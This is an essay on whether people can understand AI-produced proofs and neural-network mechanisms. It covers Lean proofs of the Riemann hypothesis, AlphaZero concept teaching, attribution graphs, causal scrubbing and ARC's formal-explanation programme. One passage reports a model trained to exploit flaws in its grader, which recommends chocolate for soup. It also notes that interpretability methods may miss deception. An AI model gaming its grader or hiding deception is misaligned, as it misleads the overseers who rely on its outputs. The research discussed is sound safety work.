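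Siniša Slijepčević's team at the University of Zagreb produced the newest account, using their own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the code into an article in a few days. Slijepčević told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that they had also given the proof a much clearer logical structure. He believes theirs was the first written account of the whole proof, although the other long expositions came out at about the same time.

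### Six pages and a gap on purpose

Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note dated 2 December. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Each sample at j⁴ gets a weight of 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so it stands in for the numbers up to the next sample.

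Holtz then proves that if the average of these samples stays below a certain ceiling, the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the zeta function had even one zero off the line, the sum would swing upwards so strongly that the average would exceed the ceiling. Sampling at fourth powers captures enough of the swing to detect it. The proof of this uses only results known before 20 November.

Holtz doesn't prove that the average stays below the ceiling. That is the hardest part of the argument, and the note leaves it to the Lean proof, which uses the chain of theta lifts. A reader can therefore understand one important link in six pages and rely on a machine for the other. This is a sensible way to divide the work, and the Liquid Tensor team did something similar when it used results that someone else had proved. But a careful reader would also want to find the inequality in the Lean code and confirm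 that it matches the one in the note, since the tools that compared statements covered only the five main theorems.

Even Holtz's note, which was meant to help people understand an AI's proof, was produced with help from ChatGPT. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (December 2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard has said no human yet fully understands the proof. In under two weeks, people have gone from almost no understanding of it to a good outline, and they can now look up any step. But there is not yet a checked account that connects the outline to all the details.

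Proofs written by humans can also take a long time to understand. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem without AI, has a rival draft proof of more than 900 pages. Mathematicians are still working through it, and Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

### Who would notice a misleading summary?

The 250,000-page figure, which was a joke, shows how easily a false detail gets into a summary. ITHome used it to estimate that a written version of the compact proof would have fewer than 1,300 pages. The arithmetic was correct, since 76,000 lines are about 0.5% of 15 million, and 0.5% of 250,000 is about 1,300. MeteoWeb still reported the 250,000 pages as genuine in December, more than a week after Alpöge's apology. No checker could have caught the error, because nothing in the Lean files depends on the number of pages.

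A mathematical summary can go wrong in the same way, for instance by leaving out a condition that a lemma needs. The original author would normally be the first to notice, but Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around the proof, so he may miss mistakes outside his own field.

Specialists can check the rest between them, with an expert on theta functions, for example, judging the steps that use those functions. They would probably catch a false lemma, but they are less likely to notice mismatches with the code like those in the Navier–Stokes paper. Matching each lemma with its Lean theorem is laborious but possible now that there are 792 files. It was hopeless when there were 175,187 with almost no comments.

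Comparing several independent summaries would also help. If the 1,687-page and 1,155-page expositions differ on a step, either at least one is wrong or they take different routes. Their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are correct if the same AI model had drafted both.

Mathematicians can also test a summary by using it to prove something new in Lean. If the summary omits a necessary condition, the kernel will reject the new proof or they will have to find the missing condition. In an early example, the organisation Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended Alpöge's method to another family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that the new code compiled, but the code relies on three axioms beyond the standard ones, each standing for a published theorem that nobody has yet proved in Lean. Someone still has to check that these axioms match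 the published theorems, and a mistake in one could undermine the whole extension.

### Second proofs

McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao urged mathematicians to put more effort into digesting proofs and less into being first. Tao thinks the most valuable stage comes when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Several results from 2026 already have a second proof, though a second proof is not always a better version of the first.

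A short summary of a theorem often loses details that show how strong the result is. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, says that the real part of a zero can never exceed some fixed number below 1. OpenAI published a proof on 30 September in which that number is 7/8. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026) gave another proof, in which it is 599/600. The later result is much weaker, since the Riemann hypothesis puts the number at 1/2. Someone who heard only that both papers prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis could easily think that one could replace the other.

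Other second proofs have led to improvements. In August 2026 Alpöge and Furman proved that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line and are simple (not repeated). *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a preprint by Knausgård from October that raises the share to 67.35%. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October also led to an extension by Strassle and an improved algorithm by Majdoddin. Varying a result and applying it elsewhere is good evidence of understanding, and it took only a few weeks in each case.

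### When there may be no short version

Chess endgame tables may contain facts that have no short explanation. To build such a table, a computer starts with every possible checkmate involving a few pieces and works backwards. It finds all the positions from which a player can force one of these checkmates in one move, then in two, and so on. Tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion of them. In some of these positions, a player can force a win, but it takes over 500 moves against the best defence. For most of those moves, even strong players can't see what the winning side is trying to do. The chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would play such endings no better than a beginner.

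People do better with shorter wins. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson set a computer to defend with a rook against a queen, using a table. Experts considered this ending a routine win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne had 50 moves to win from a position that takes 31 with perfect play, and he failed. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again, and won on the fiftieth move. Browne had condensed part of the table into a method he could use at the board, which often missed the best move but still won. A method that loses a little accuracy at each step may be useless for a win that takes 500 moves, if a single mistake can forfeit the win.

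Algorithmic information theory gives a more general reason for doubt. It measures the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, but fewer than 2^999,991 programs that are at least ten bits shorter than those strings. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 512 of the strings can be shortened by even ten bits. For almost all strings, the shortest description is practically as long as the string.

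This result is less worrying than it sounds, because nearly all of those strings are random noise that nobody wants explained. The chess tables, by contrast, are extremely simple in this theory, because a short program containing the rules of chess and the method of working backwards will print all of them. But a player can't run that program in their head. An explanation has to be short enough to remember and quick enough to use, which is Michie's human window again.

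Some short statements have only very long proofs. Suppose that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could calculate from n. A computer could then try every proof up to that limit and so decide whether a given statement was provable. Turing showed that no mechanical method can decide this for every statement. So for any such limit, some short statements have proofs, but none within the limit. New axioms can make some of these proofs much shorter, but then people have to decide whether to believe the axioms.

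Nobody knows how many theorems that people care about are like this. Such theorems are also hard to recognise, because no general method can find the shortest description of a string or the shortest proof of a theorem. On 25 November the Riemann proof was more than 99% shorter than it had been the day before, when the volunteers' attempts to trim it could have been taken as evidence that it was nearly as short as possible.

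### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best evidence that people can learn condensed superhuman knowledge also comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have and to teach those ideas to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

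AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had considered, and looked for patterns in the numbers that consistently separated the two. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, then discarded those that seemed as common in human games as in AlphaZero's own.

They also tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. If this didn't make the weaker program choose the stronger one's moves more often in new positions, they dropped the concept. They could therefore check whether the condensed version carried any useful content before a person spent time on it, which usually isn't possible with a prose summary.

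Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the program's style. The result is still impressive, because these players had already spent their lives studying chess and had very little time to learn. By contrast, online players got worse at a much simpler game after Ai and colleagues taught them a seven-part rule for it.

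The grandmasters learned from examples, without verbal definitions of the concepts. They could relate each new pattern to thousands they already knew, as chess masters do when they recall a position at a glance. The same examples would probably mean little to a novice. The researchers also chose concepts that a weaker player had been able to learn, so the grandmasters' success shows that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be condensed for people, but not how much.

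## Can explanations of what happens inside a neural network be checked?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas learned to choose better moves, but they did not learn how its neural network produces a move. Learning that would require an explanation of the network's mechanism and a way to check whether the explanation was right. People have a growing set of tests for such explanations, but none is as decisive as Lean's kernel is for proofs.

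A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier neurons, combines them using weights that the network learned in training, and passes on the result. Developers can print out all of these numbers, and the printout would be a faithful account of how the model reached an answer. For a large model, it would contain billions of unlabelled numbers, so people would learn little from reading it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, look for a shorter account in terms that people recognise.

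### From neurons to a diagram

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presents a method for diagramming how a language model chose a single word. The researchers first build a more readable stand-in, called the replacement model, in which units called features take the place of the model's neurons. A single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. The researchers therefore train a second network to do the neurons' work with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the largest set had 30 million features.

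Next, the researchers take one prompt and calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of every later feature. This produces an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features, words of the prompt and possible next words, and the arrows show influence. The influences on a feature add up, so influences of +5, +2 and −1 from three other features total 6.

About a hundred features are active at each word, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software prunes the graph by deleting the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

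Finally, a researcher sorts the remaining features into groups called supernodes. When the model had to complete an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one node. The finished diagram may have fewer than ten boxes, few enough for a reader to handle as chunks.

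The replacement model is only an approximation. In a test that used a smaller model and excluded the easiest prompts, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time. When researchers study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs identical. But nobody can interpret these terms, and two systems with the same output may work differently. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, without explaining them. A reader can see that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why it moved.

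### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

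In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. These two groups together activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the diagram by changing the activity of these groups inside the original model:

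| Change inside the model | What the model then answered |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features that promote naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

The researchers found the California features by asking the model the same question about Oakland. They labelled and grouped the features before making any changes, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. The answer "Sacramento" is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. But the test doesn't show that the diagram includes everything that matters.

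### Two hours for one word

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyze one prompt. The estimate comes from a podcast by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs. Each graph explains one word of output, so at that rate an answer of 500 words would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

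Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and concluded that a faithful description would apparently need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

Condensing a graph loses more of the mechanism. Birardi measured this for the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Features carried 72% of the influence from the question to the answer in the full graph but 57% in the condensed version, which left 43% outside the part that a person would read. Birardi accepted this loss to make the diagram legible.

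AI models can now do much of the sorting. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to describe each feature in a graph and then group the descriptions. The method was tested on 100 questions like the Dallas one, about cities in US states and in countries. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two others, it failed to group the right features, though they were in the graph, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such features. A small graph cost about five cents to annotate, and one with nearly 600 features cost about 60 cents.

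These questions were easy to grade because the researchers already knew what the intermediate step should be. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the more intricate mechanism that earlier work had revealed. Patel and colleagues also found the groups at least as interpretable as ones that people had made for 15 graphs. But a language model scored the groups on whether their descriptions fitted their contents, and a well-described group can still be the wrong one for explaining the computation.

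Graphs cost little enough to produce that researchers can search many of them for surprises. The team produced graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had another model rate how interesting they were, and read ten. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model under study was about to write "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, perhaps because the model was already preparing to write "Fork of the Flathead River", which it then wrote. This is a good way to find examples, but a person who reads ten graphs in 1,000 depends on the rating model to rate anything important highly, because they won't see the other 990.

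Researchers may not need a replacement model. Patel and colleagues also ran their method on Gemma's own neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that using neurons instead of features can give useful insights. Arora, Wu and colleagues went further in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and argued that a circuit can consist of relatively few neurons. If this holds generally, researchers could explain the model using its own neurons, without the replacement model's errors or its tens of millions of extra features. An explanation of everything the model does would still have to cover a great many neurons and the connections between them.

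### Does a short account exist?

In AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that any amount of this work can condense a model that fills terabytes into something a person can hold in mind. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if simple rules explained how a network recognises a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago. They also describe a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components explained the behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

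Automation weakens the complaint that explanations take months of labour, but it doesn't help if an explanation stops being accurate when someone rewords the prompt. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites further evidence of this problem from researchers who used one popular method and found markedly different circuits when they paraphrased the prompts defining the same behaviour.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns of activity, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule. Two years earlier, in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, explained that he preferred to start with small parts because people who look for a particular pattern in a network often find one that isn't there. For example, an image network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in earlier layers than its detector for dog heads.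 A simple test that combines these will appear to find a dog-head detector in a layer that has none. Researchers who understand the parts can check such claims.

Olah also hopes that the parts are organised. A database with millions of entries can be manageable because the entries share a structure. Similarly, many features seem to come in families. For example, some language models appear to have neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. If there were 1,000 words and 50 languages, a person who understood the pattern would understand 50,000 neurons at once. There may also be larger structures, comparable to the heart or the respiratory system in anatomy, which would resemble SF's hierarchy of digit groups. But most of Olah's examples came from image networks, and he calls all of this speculative.

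He also had misgivings about leaving the work to AI models. People who use one AI system to audit another have to trust the auditor, and both systems may fail in the same situations. He suggested that AI could speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

In 2025 the researchers Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi conjectured that people can understand the explanations to be found in neural networks. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. The principle closely resembles Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that can be understood, and it is equally unproven. The grandmasters' progress is slight evidence for it, but they were given only concepts that a weaker program could learn.

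### A theorem against perfect explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The task is complex, meaning that even the shortest program that turns a typical input into the right output is long.
- The AI performs well, so it gives a high probability to the right outputs.
- People can interpret the explanation, which requires it to be short.
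- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output as precisely as anyone wants.

The proof relies on data compression. Someone with a completely faithful explanation knows the AI's probabilities and can use them to write the right output in code. The code is short if the AI gave that output a high probability. Together, the explanation and the code describe the output, so they can't be shorter than its shortest possible description. Leaving out some small terms, this gives:

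length of explanation ≥ complexity of the output − length of the code

Suppose the shortest description of a good answer takes 10,000 bits and the code takes 2,000. A completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on that prompt then needs at least 8,000 bits, or about 1,100 characters of plain text.

That is only a long paragraph, and for a one-word answer like "Austin" the theorem's minimum length is almost zero. The minimum depends on how complex the outputs are, not directly on the size of the model. Nobody can calculate it for a real system, because no general method finds shortest descriptions. The theorem therefore supports Hendrycks and Hiscott in principle but doesn't show that an adequate account must be anywhere near a terabyte.

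It also doesn't cover explanations that are nearly faithful. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only what matters for a given use. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) had already studied explanations that allow some error. It found that for functions that change gradually, the explanation's complexity can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input has ten ranges to consider, ten inputs give ten billion cases.

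How much an explanation must cover depends on the question. A few groups of features are enough to show that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin". Showing that a model will never deceive anyone requires an explanation that covers every situation.

### Testing an account by interfering with the model

People can test an explanation without understanding all of it, because a computer can change parts of the model and measure what happens. They only have to work out what the explanation implies about each change. Replacing Texas with California was a test of this kind.

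The results can be ambiguous. Claude adds 36 and 59 with one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. If that were the reason, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Claude answered 91. The two paths seem to be separate, but the 98 probably matched the explanation by coincidence.

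Some of these tests cannot fail. Researchers often hold part of the network fixed during an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues point out that certain effects within that part must then match the graph, and they give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more systematic test called causal scrubbing. Suppose an account claims that the model finds Austin only by way of the state. Researchers could replace the activity of the state features with their activity on a prompt about Houston, which is also in Texas, and the answer should stay the same. They could also replace everything the account treats as irrelevant with activity from random prompts. If the model is still just as likely to answer "Austin", the account passes. This account would probably not pass, because the second replacement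 would remove the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Causal scrubbing can therefore detect that an explanation is missing a part, even one no one has thought of, which makes it a much stronger test than switching off the parts a researcher already suspects. But a wrong explanation can still pass if its errors cancel out, such as when one replacement makes the right answer more likely and another makes it less likely. The score also covers only the prompts researchers tried.

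Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to check an explanation on infinitely many inputs. They feed the same input to the whole network and to a circuit that is supposed to explain it. A verification program tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount, for any input within a small distance of some chosen examples. They tested this on image-recognition networks. Circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to an image, while the new method produced circuits guaranteed to stay within the set amount. The guarantee applies only close to the chosen images, and these networks are far simpler than a large language model.

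### Proofs that depend on understanding

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues turned explanations of how a model works into proofs of how well it performs. They trained small models to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model.

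A shorter proof needs an account of how the model works. These models attend most to the largest number in a list and copy it to the output. A proof that both steps work for a whole class of lists removes the need to run the model on each list. The proof gives a minimum accuracy, which may be well below the model's actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more faithful account led to a stronger guarantee for a given length.

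This measures understanding without relying on whether anyone feels persuaded. If an explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof built on it will guarantee little. A computer can check the proof, so people need to read only the statement about accuracy.

The method has trouble with small, patternless irregularities in the weights. Suppose the right answer leads by 7 points, and ten irregularities can each add or subtract 1. If each is equally likely to go either way, they overturn the lead only about 1% of the time. But a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for all ten subtracting at once, so it can't guarantee the right answer. In a model with many layers, these allowances add up, and the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Nobody has produced a useful compact proof for a large language model.

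### Explanations meant for machines

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, wants to relax the standard of proof. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed the presumption of independence, which lets people treat quantities in an argument as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them. In the example with ten irregularities, they could estimate a failure rate of 1% without proving that the worst case never happens. If someone later shows that the irregularities tend to occur together, the estimate changes. Such an argument can be much shorter than a proof, but its conclusion can be wrong.

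ARC wants to find a formal explanation of why a model behaves as it does on its training data. The explanation could be as large as the model, but a computer would find and use it, so no person would need to read it. This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, which is about explanations short enough for people to understand.

One way to judge such an explanation is to count the coincidences it assumes or leaves unexplained, which ARC's Jacob Hilton has called surprise accounting. If a model gets 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, there are 1,000 bits of surprise to explain, because coin flips would do the same with probability 1 in 2^1000. An explanation might assume facts worth 200 bits and leave another 50 bits unexplained. Its total of 250 bits is far better than 1,000, and a computer could in principle calculate this total without anyone understanding the explanation.

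In ARC's best-known example of how this could be used, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. In training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief later puts a photograph in front of the camera, the AI may make the same prediction, but for a different reason. A program with a formal explanation of the AI's behaviour in training could detect that the explanation no longer accounts for the prediction and raise an alarm, even if the program had no information about thieves.

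The plan deals with limited human memory, but people would have to trust the program that evaluates explanations. That program could give a wrong result if an explanation includes only the connections favouring one conclusion. It would also need to separate dangerous changes of mechanism from ordinary ones, because a new situation can be harmless. ARC has worked out parts of the theory and tested some on small models, but no one has such an explanation for a frontier model.

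### How hard is it to find and check a circuit?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examined how much computation it takes to find a circuit that explains a behaviour. It studied multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of language models. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output on its own as the whole network does.

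For a single input, anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it. But finding one below a given size is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers and for several standard kinds of approximation.

Circuits that have to match the network on every input are harder still, because even checking them is hard. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2^300 possible inputs, far too many to try. One disagreement proves the circuit wrong, but there may be no short proof that it always matches the network. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difference helps explain why researchers often find circuits that look faithful on their examples but fail on others.

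Some easier tasks remain, such as finding a circuit with at least one component it can't do without. Suppose someone lines up a million components and removes them from one end. The whole network behaves correctly and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component must break the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests. The circuit just before that point needs the next component in line, though it may also contain thousands that it doesn't need.

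A circuit can be larger than necessary even when every part seems essential. In a simplified version of an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network adds three parts, x, y and −y. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a researcher who switches off one part at a time will conclude that all three matter. But x alone gives the right output, because y and −y cancel.

The hardness results depend on two assumptions: that P and NP differ, and that two classes called FPT and W[1] differ. Adolfi and colleagues use the second for results about restricted networks, such as those with few layers. The standard problem in W[1] is to find k people in a crowd of n who all know one another. Trying every group of k takes roughly n^k steps. If FPT and W[1] were equal, some method would take a number of steps that is only a fixed power of n, multiplied by a factor that depends on k alone.

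Both assumptions are still open, even though the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026 with a proof that OpenAI checked in Lean. The new algorithms are too slow to show that P equals NP. The hypothesis would have implied that FPT and W[1] differ. That argument no longer works, but the two classes may still differ. All these results also concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier to analyse.

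### Why there is no kernel for mechanisms

No program checks an account of how a large model works for missing steps, as Lean's kernel does for a proof. A diagram can consist entirely of real influences and still leave out the one that matters, with nothing to mark the gap. The correction terms in an attribution graph measure how much the features failed to capture, but don't identify what they missed.

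A verification program that worked on models of any size would help, but it would compare only the outputs of the circuit and the model, and would not check the labels people give to the circuit's parts. For example, in a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The feature did help to represent Jordan in that prompt, but a reader who saw only its label would have the wrong idea of what it does elsewhere.

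An incomplete explanation can also pass a direct test. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. One flaw was that the system favoured recipes with chocolate. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features they had found to represent the grading system's flaws, the answer changed to "vegetables", which seems to confirm that the model was trying to get a better grade. But the graph showed that most of the support for "chocolate" came from other paths, including features for herbs that are normally active in recipes without chocolate. Training had apparently also built in a habit of suggesting chocolate for any recipe.

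Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss computation that matters for safety. So if they searched a model for signs of deception and found none, they would count this as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

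## What is an explanation good for if it has been checked but nobody understands it?

Lean's kernel can certify a proof that nobody has read, although no program can certify an account of how a large language model works. Philosophers have argued about what people gain from computer-checked proofs since 1976, when a computer checked the cases of the four-colour theorem.

### Can people know a theorem whose proof nobody can survey?

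In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable. A proof is formalisable if someone could write it out in a strict logical language, and surveyable if a person can go through all of it. Paulson (2023) points out in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that some formal proofs are surveyable and others are not. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof", because an experimental result now fills a gap in the reasoning.

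Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes proofs that the others can check. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the others start to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer has the same form, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable. This evidence comes from observing machines, so in his view people know the four-colour theorem partly in the way they know a temperature from a thermometer, and not by reasoning alone (a priori).

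Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether an argument is a proof, so a proof too long to survey is still a proof.

Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and argued that people can know the theorem a priori. Even someone working through a long proof by hand relies on memory. On page 40, they recall proving a lemma on page 3 and carry on without first testing whether their memory is reliable. In the essays collected in *Cognition through Understanding*, Burge distinguishes justification, which requires a person to be able to give reasons, from entitlement, which does not. People are entitled to rely on memory unless they have grounds for doubt. Burge says the same about testimony, according to Malmgren (2006), who disputes part of this view. If a speaker knows something a priori and all goes well, the listener also knows it a priori. Burge later extended the account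 to computer-aided proof, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*. The four-colour program did in each case what its authors would have done by hand, so on this view they could rely on its output much as they relied on their own memories.

This dispute barely affects how confident anyone should be in the four-colour theorem, since both sides accept it and would reconsider if someone found a bug. It matters more for AI, because Burge's defence does not cover every machine. If a neural network only outputs the claim that a map can be coloured with four colours, nobody can say what reasoning it carried out, and the only reason to trust the claim is the network's track record. But if an AI writes out a proof and a kernel checks it, someone could say at any moment what the kernel is doing, such as confirming that line 15,435 follows from two earlier lines. Philosophers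 who build on Burge conclude that people can then know the theorem a priori, even if nobody could ever follow how the AI found the proof.

### Depending on other people and on opaque processes

Long before AI, scientists depended on reasoning they could not check. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have justified the whole result alone. He argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that, similarly, in a mathematics paper with 20 authors, each may understand only their own part, "and that's fine".

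Hardwig also argued that this kind of knowledge depends on the other people's honesty as well as their skill. A kernel removes much of this dependence for formal proofs, but an explanation in ordinary prose has no such safeguard.

Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque if that person could never know them all, for instance because there are too many. By this definition, a kernel's run through 17 million lines is as opaque as a language model's computation. But people wrote the kernel's rules, can learn them, and can check whether any step is right. They can also look up any number inside a language model, but they can't tell from that number whether the model is reasoning well. This makes the model's opacity a much better reason for distrust than the kernel's.

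### When being right is enough

Some people who rely on a theorem only need to know that it is true. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, estimates that hundreds or thousands of papers have assumed the Riemann hypothesis, according to Head Topics.

One of the most useful results of this kind is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. It repeats a short calculation on a number n with a series of small starting values, called bases. A prime passes with every base, and a composite number fails with at least one, but nobody could prove that a small base would always be enough to reveal a composite. Miller proved this on the assumption that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and Eric Bach later showed, on the same assumption, that it is enough to try the bases up to 2(ln n)². For a number with 617 digits, that is about four million bases. Since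 the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, any number that passes with all of them is known to be prime. Someone who uses the test doesn't have to know why the hypothesis holds.

They do have to know exactly what has been proved. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved a conjecture of Emil Artin's about primes by assuming a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a broader family of functions. Alpöge's five theorems do not cover that family, so Artin's conjecture does not follow from them.

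Engineers can use a verified component in the same way. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. Its developers used a proof assistant to show that its translations preserve what the code means. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs by feeding random programs to several compilers. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations by the verified part of CompCert, though they did find mistakes in parts the proof did not then cover. An engineer who knows what the proof covers can use the compiler without reading the proof.

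### When someone has to understand

Adapting a method takes more than knowing that it works. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs that if two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 8² + 1². One proof consists of the equation

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this by multiplying out both sides, but it looks like a lucky accident. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is a norm, so the theorem follows at once.

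Suppose someone now asks about numbers of the form a² + 2b². A person who has only checked the equation has to start again. A person who understands the second proof can replace i with a square root of −2 and read off the answer:

(a² + 2b²)(c² + 2d²) = (ac − 2bd)² + 2(ad + bc)²

Avigad argues that understanding consists of abilities like this one, and that a theory of understanding can leave open whether a student, a community or a neural network has them. If so, an AI could understand a proof that no person does, and could adapt it and have a kernel check the result. People would need to understand the proof only to adapt it themselves or to judge which extensions were worth having. Abhishek Saha told WIRED, in an interview summarised by Head Topics, that understanding the Riemann proof might let mathematicians make new conjectures and open up new fields.

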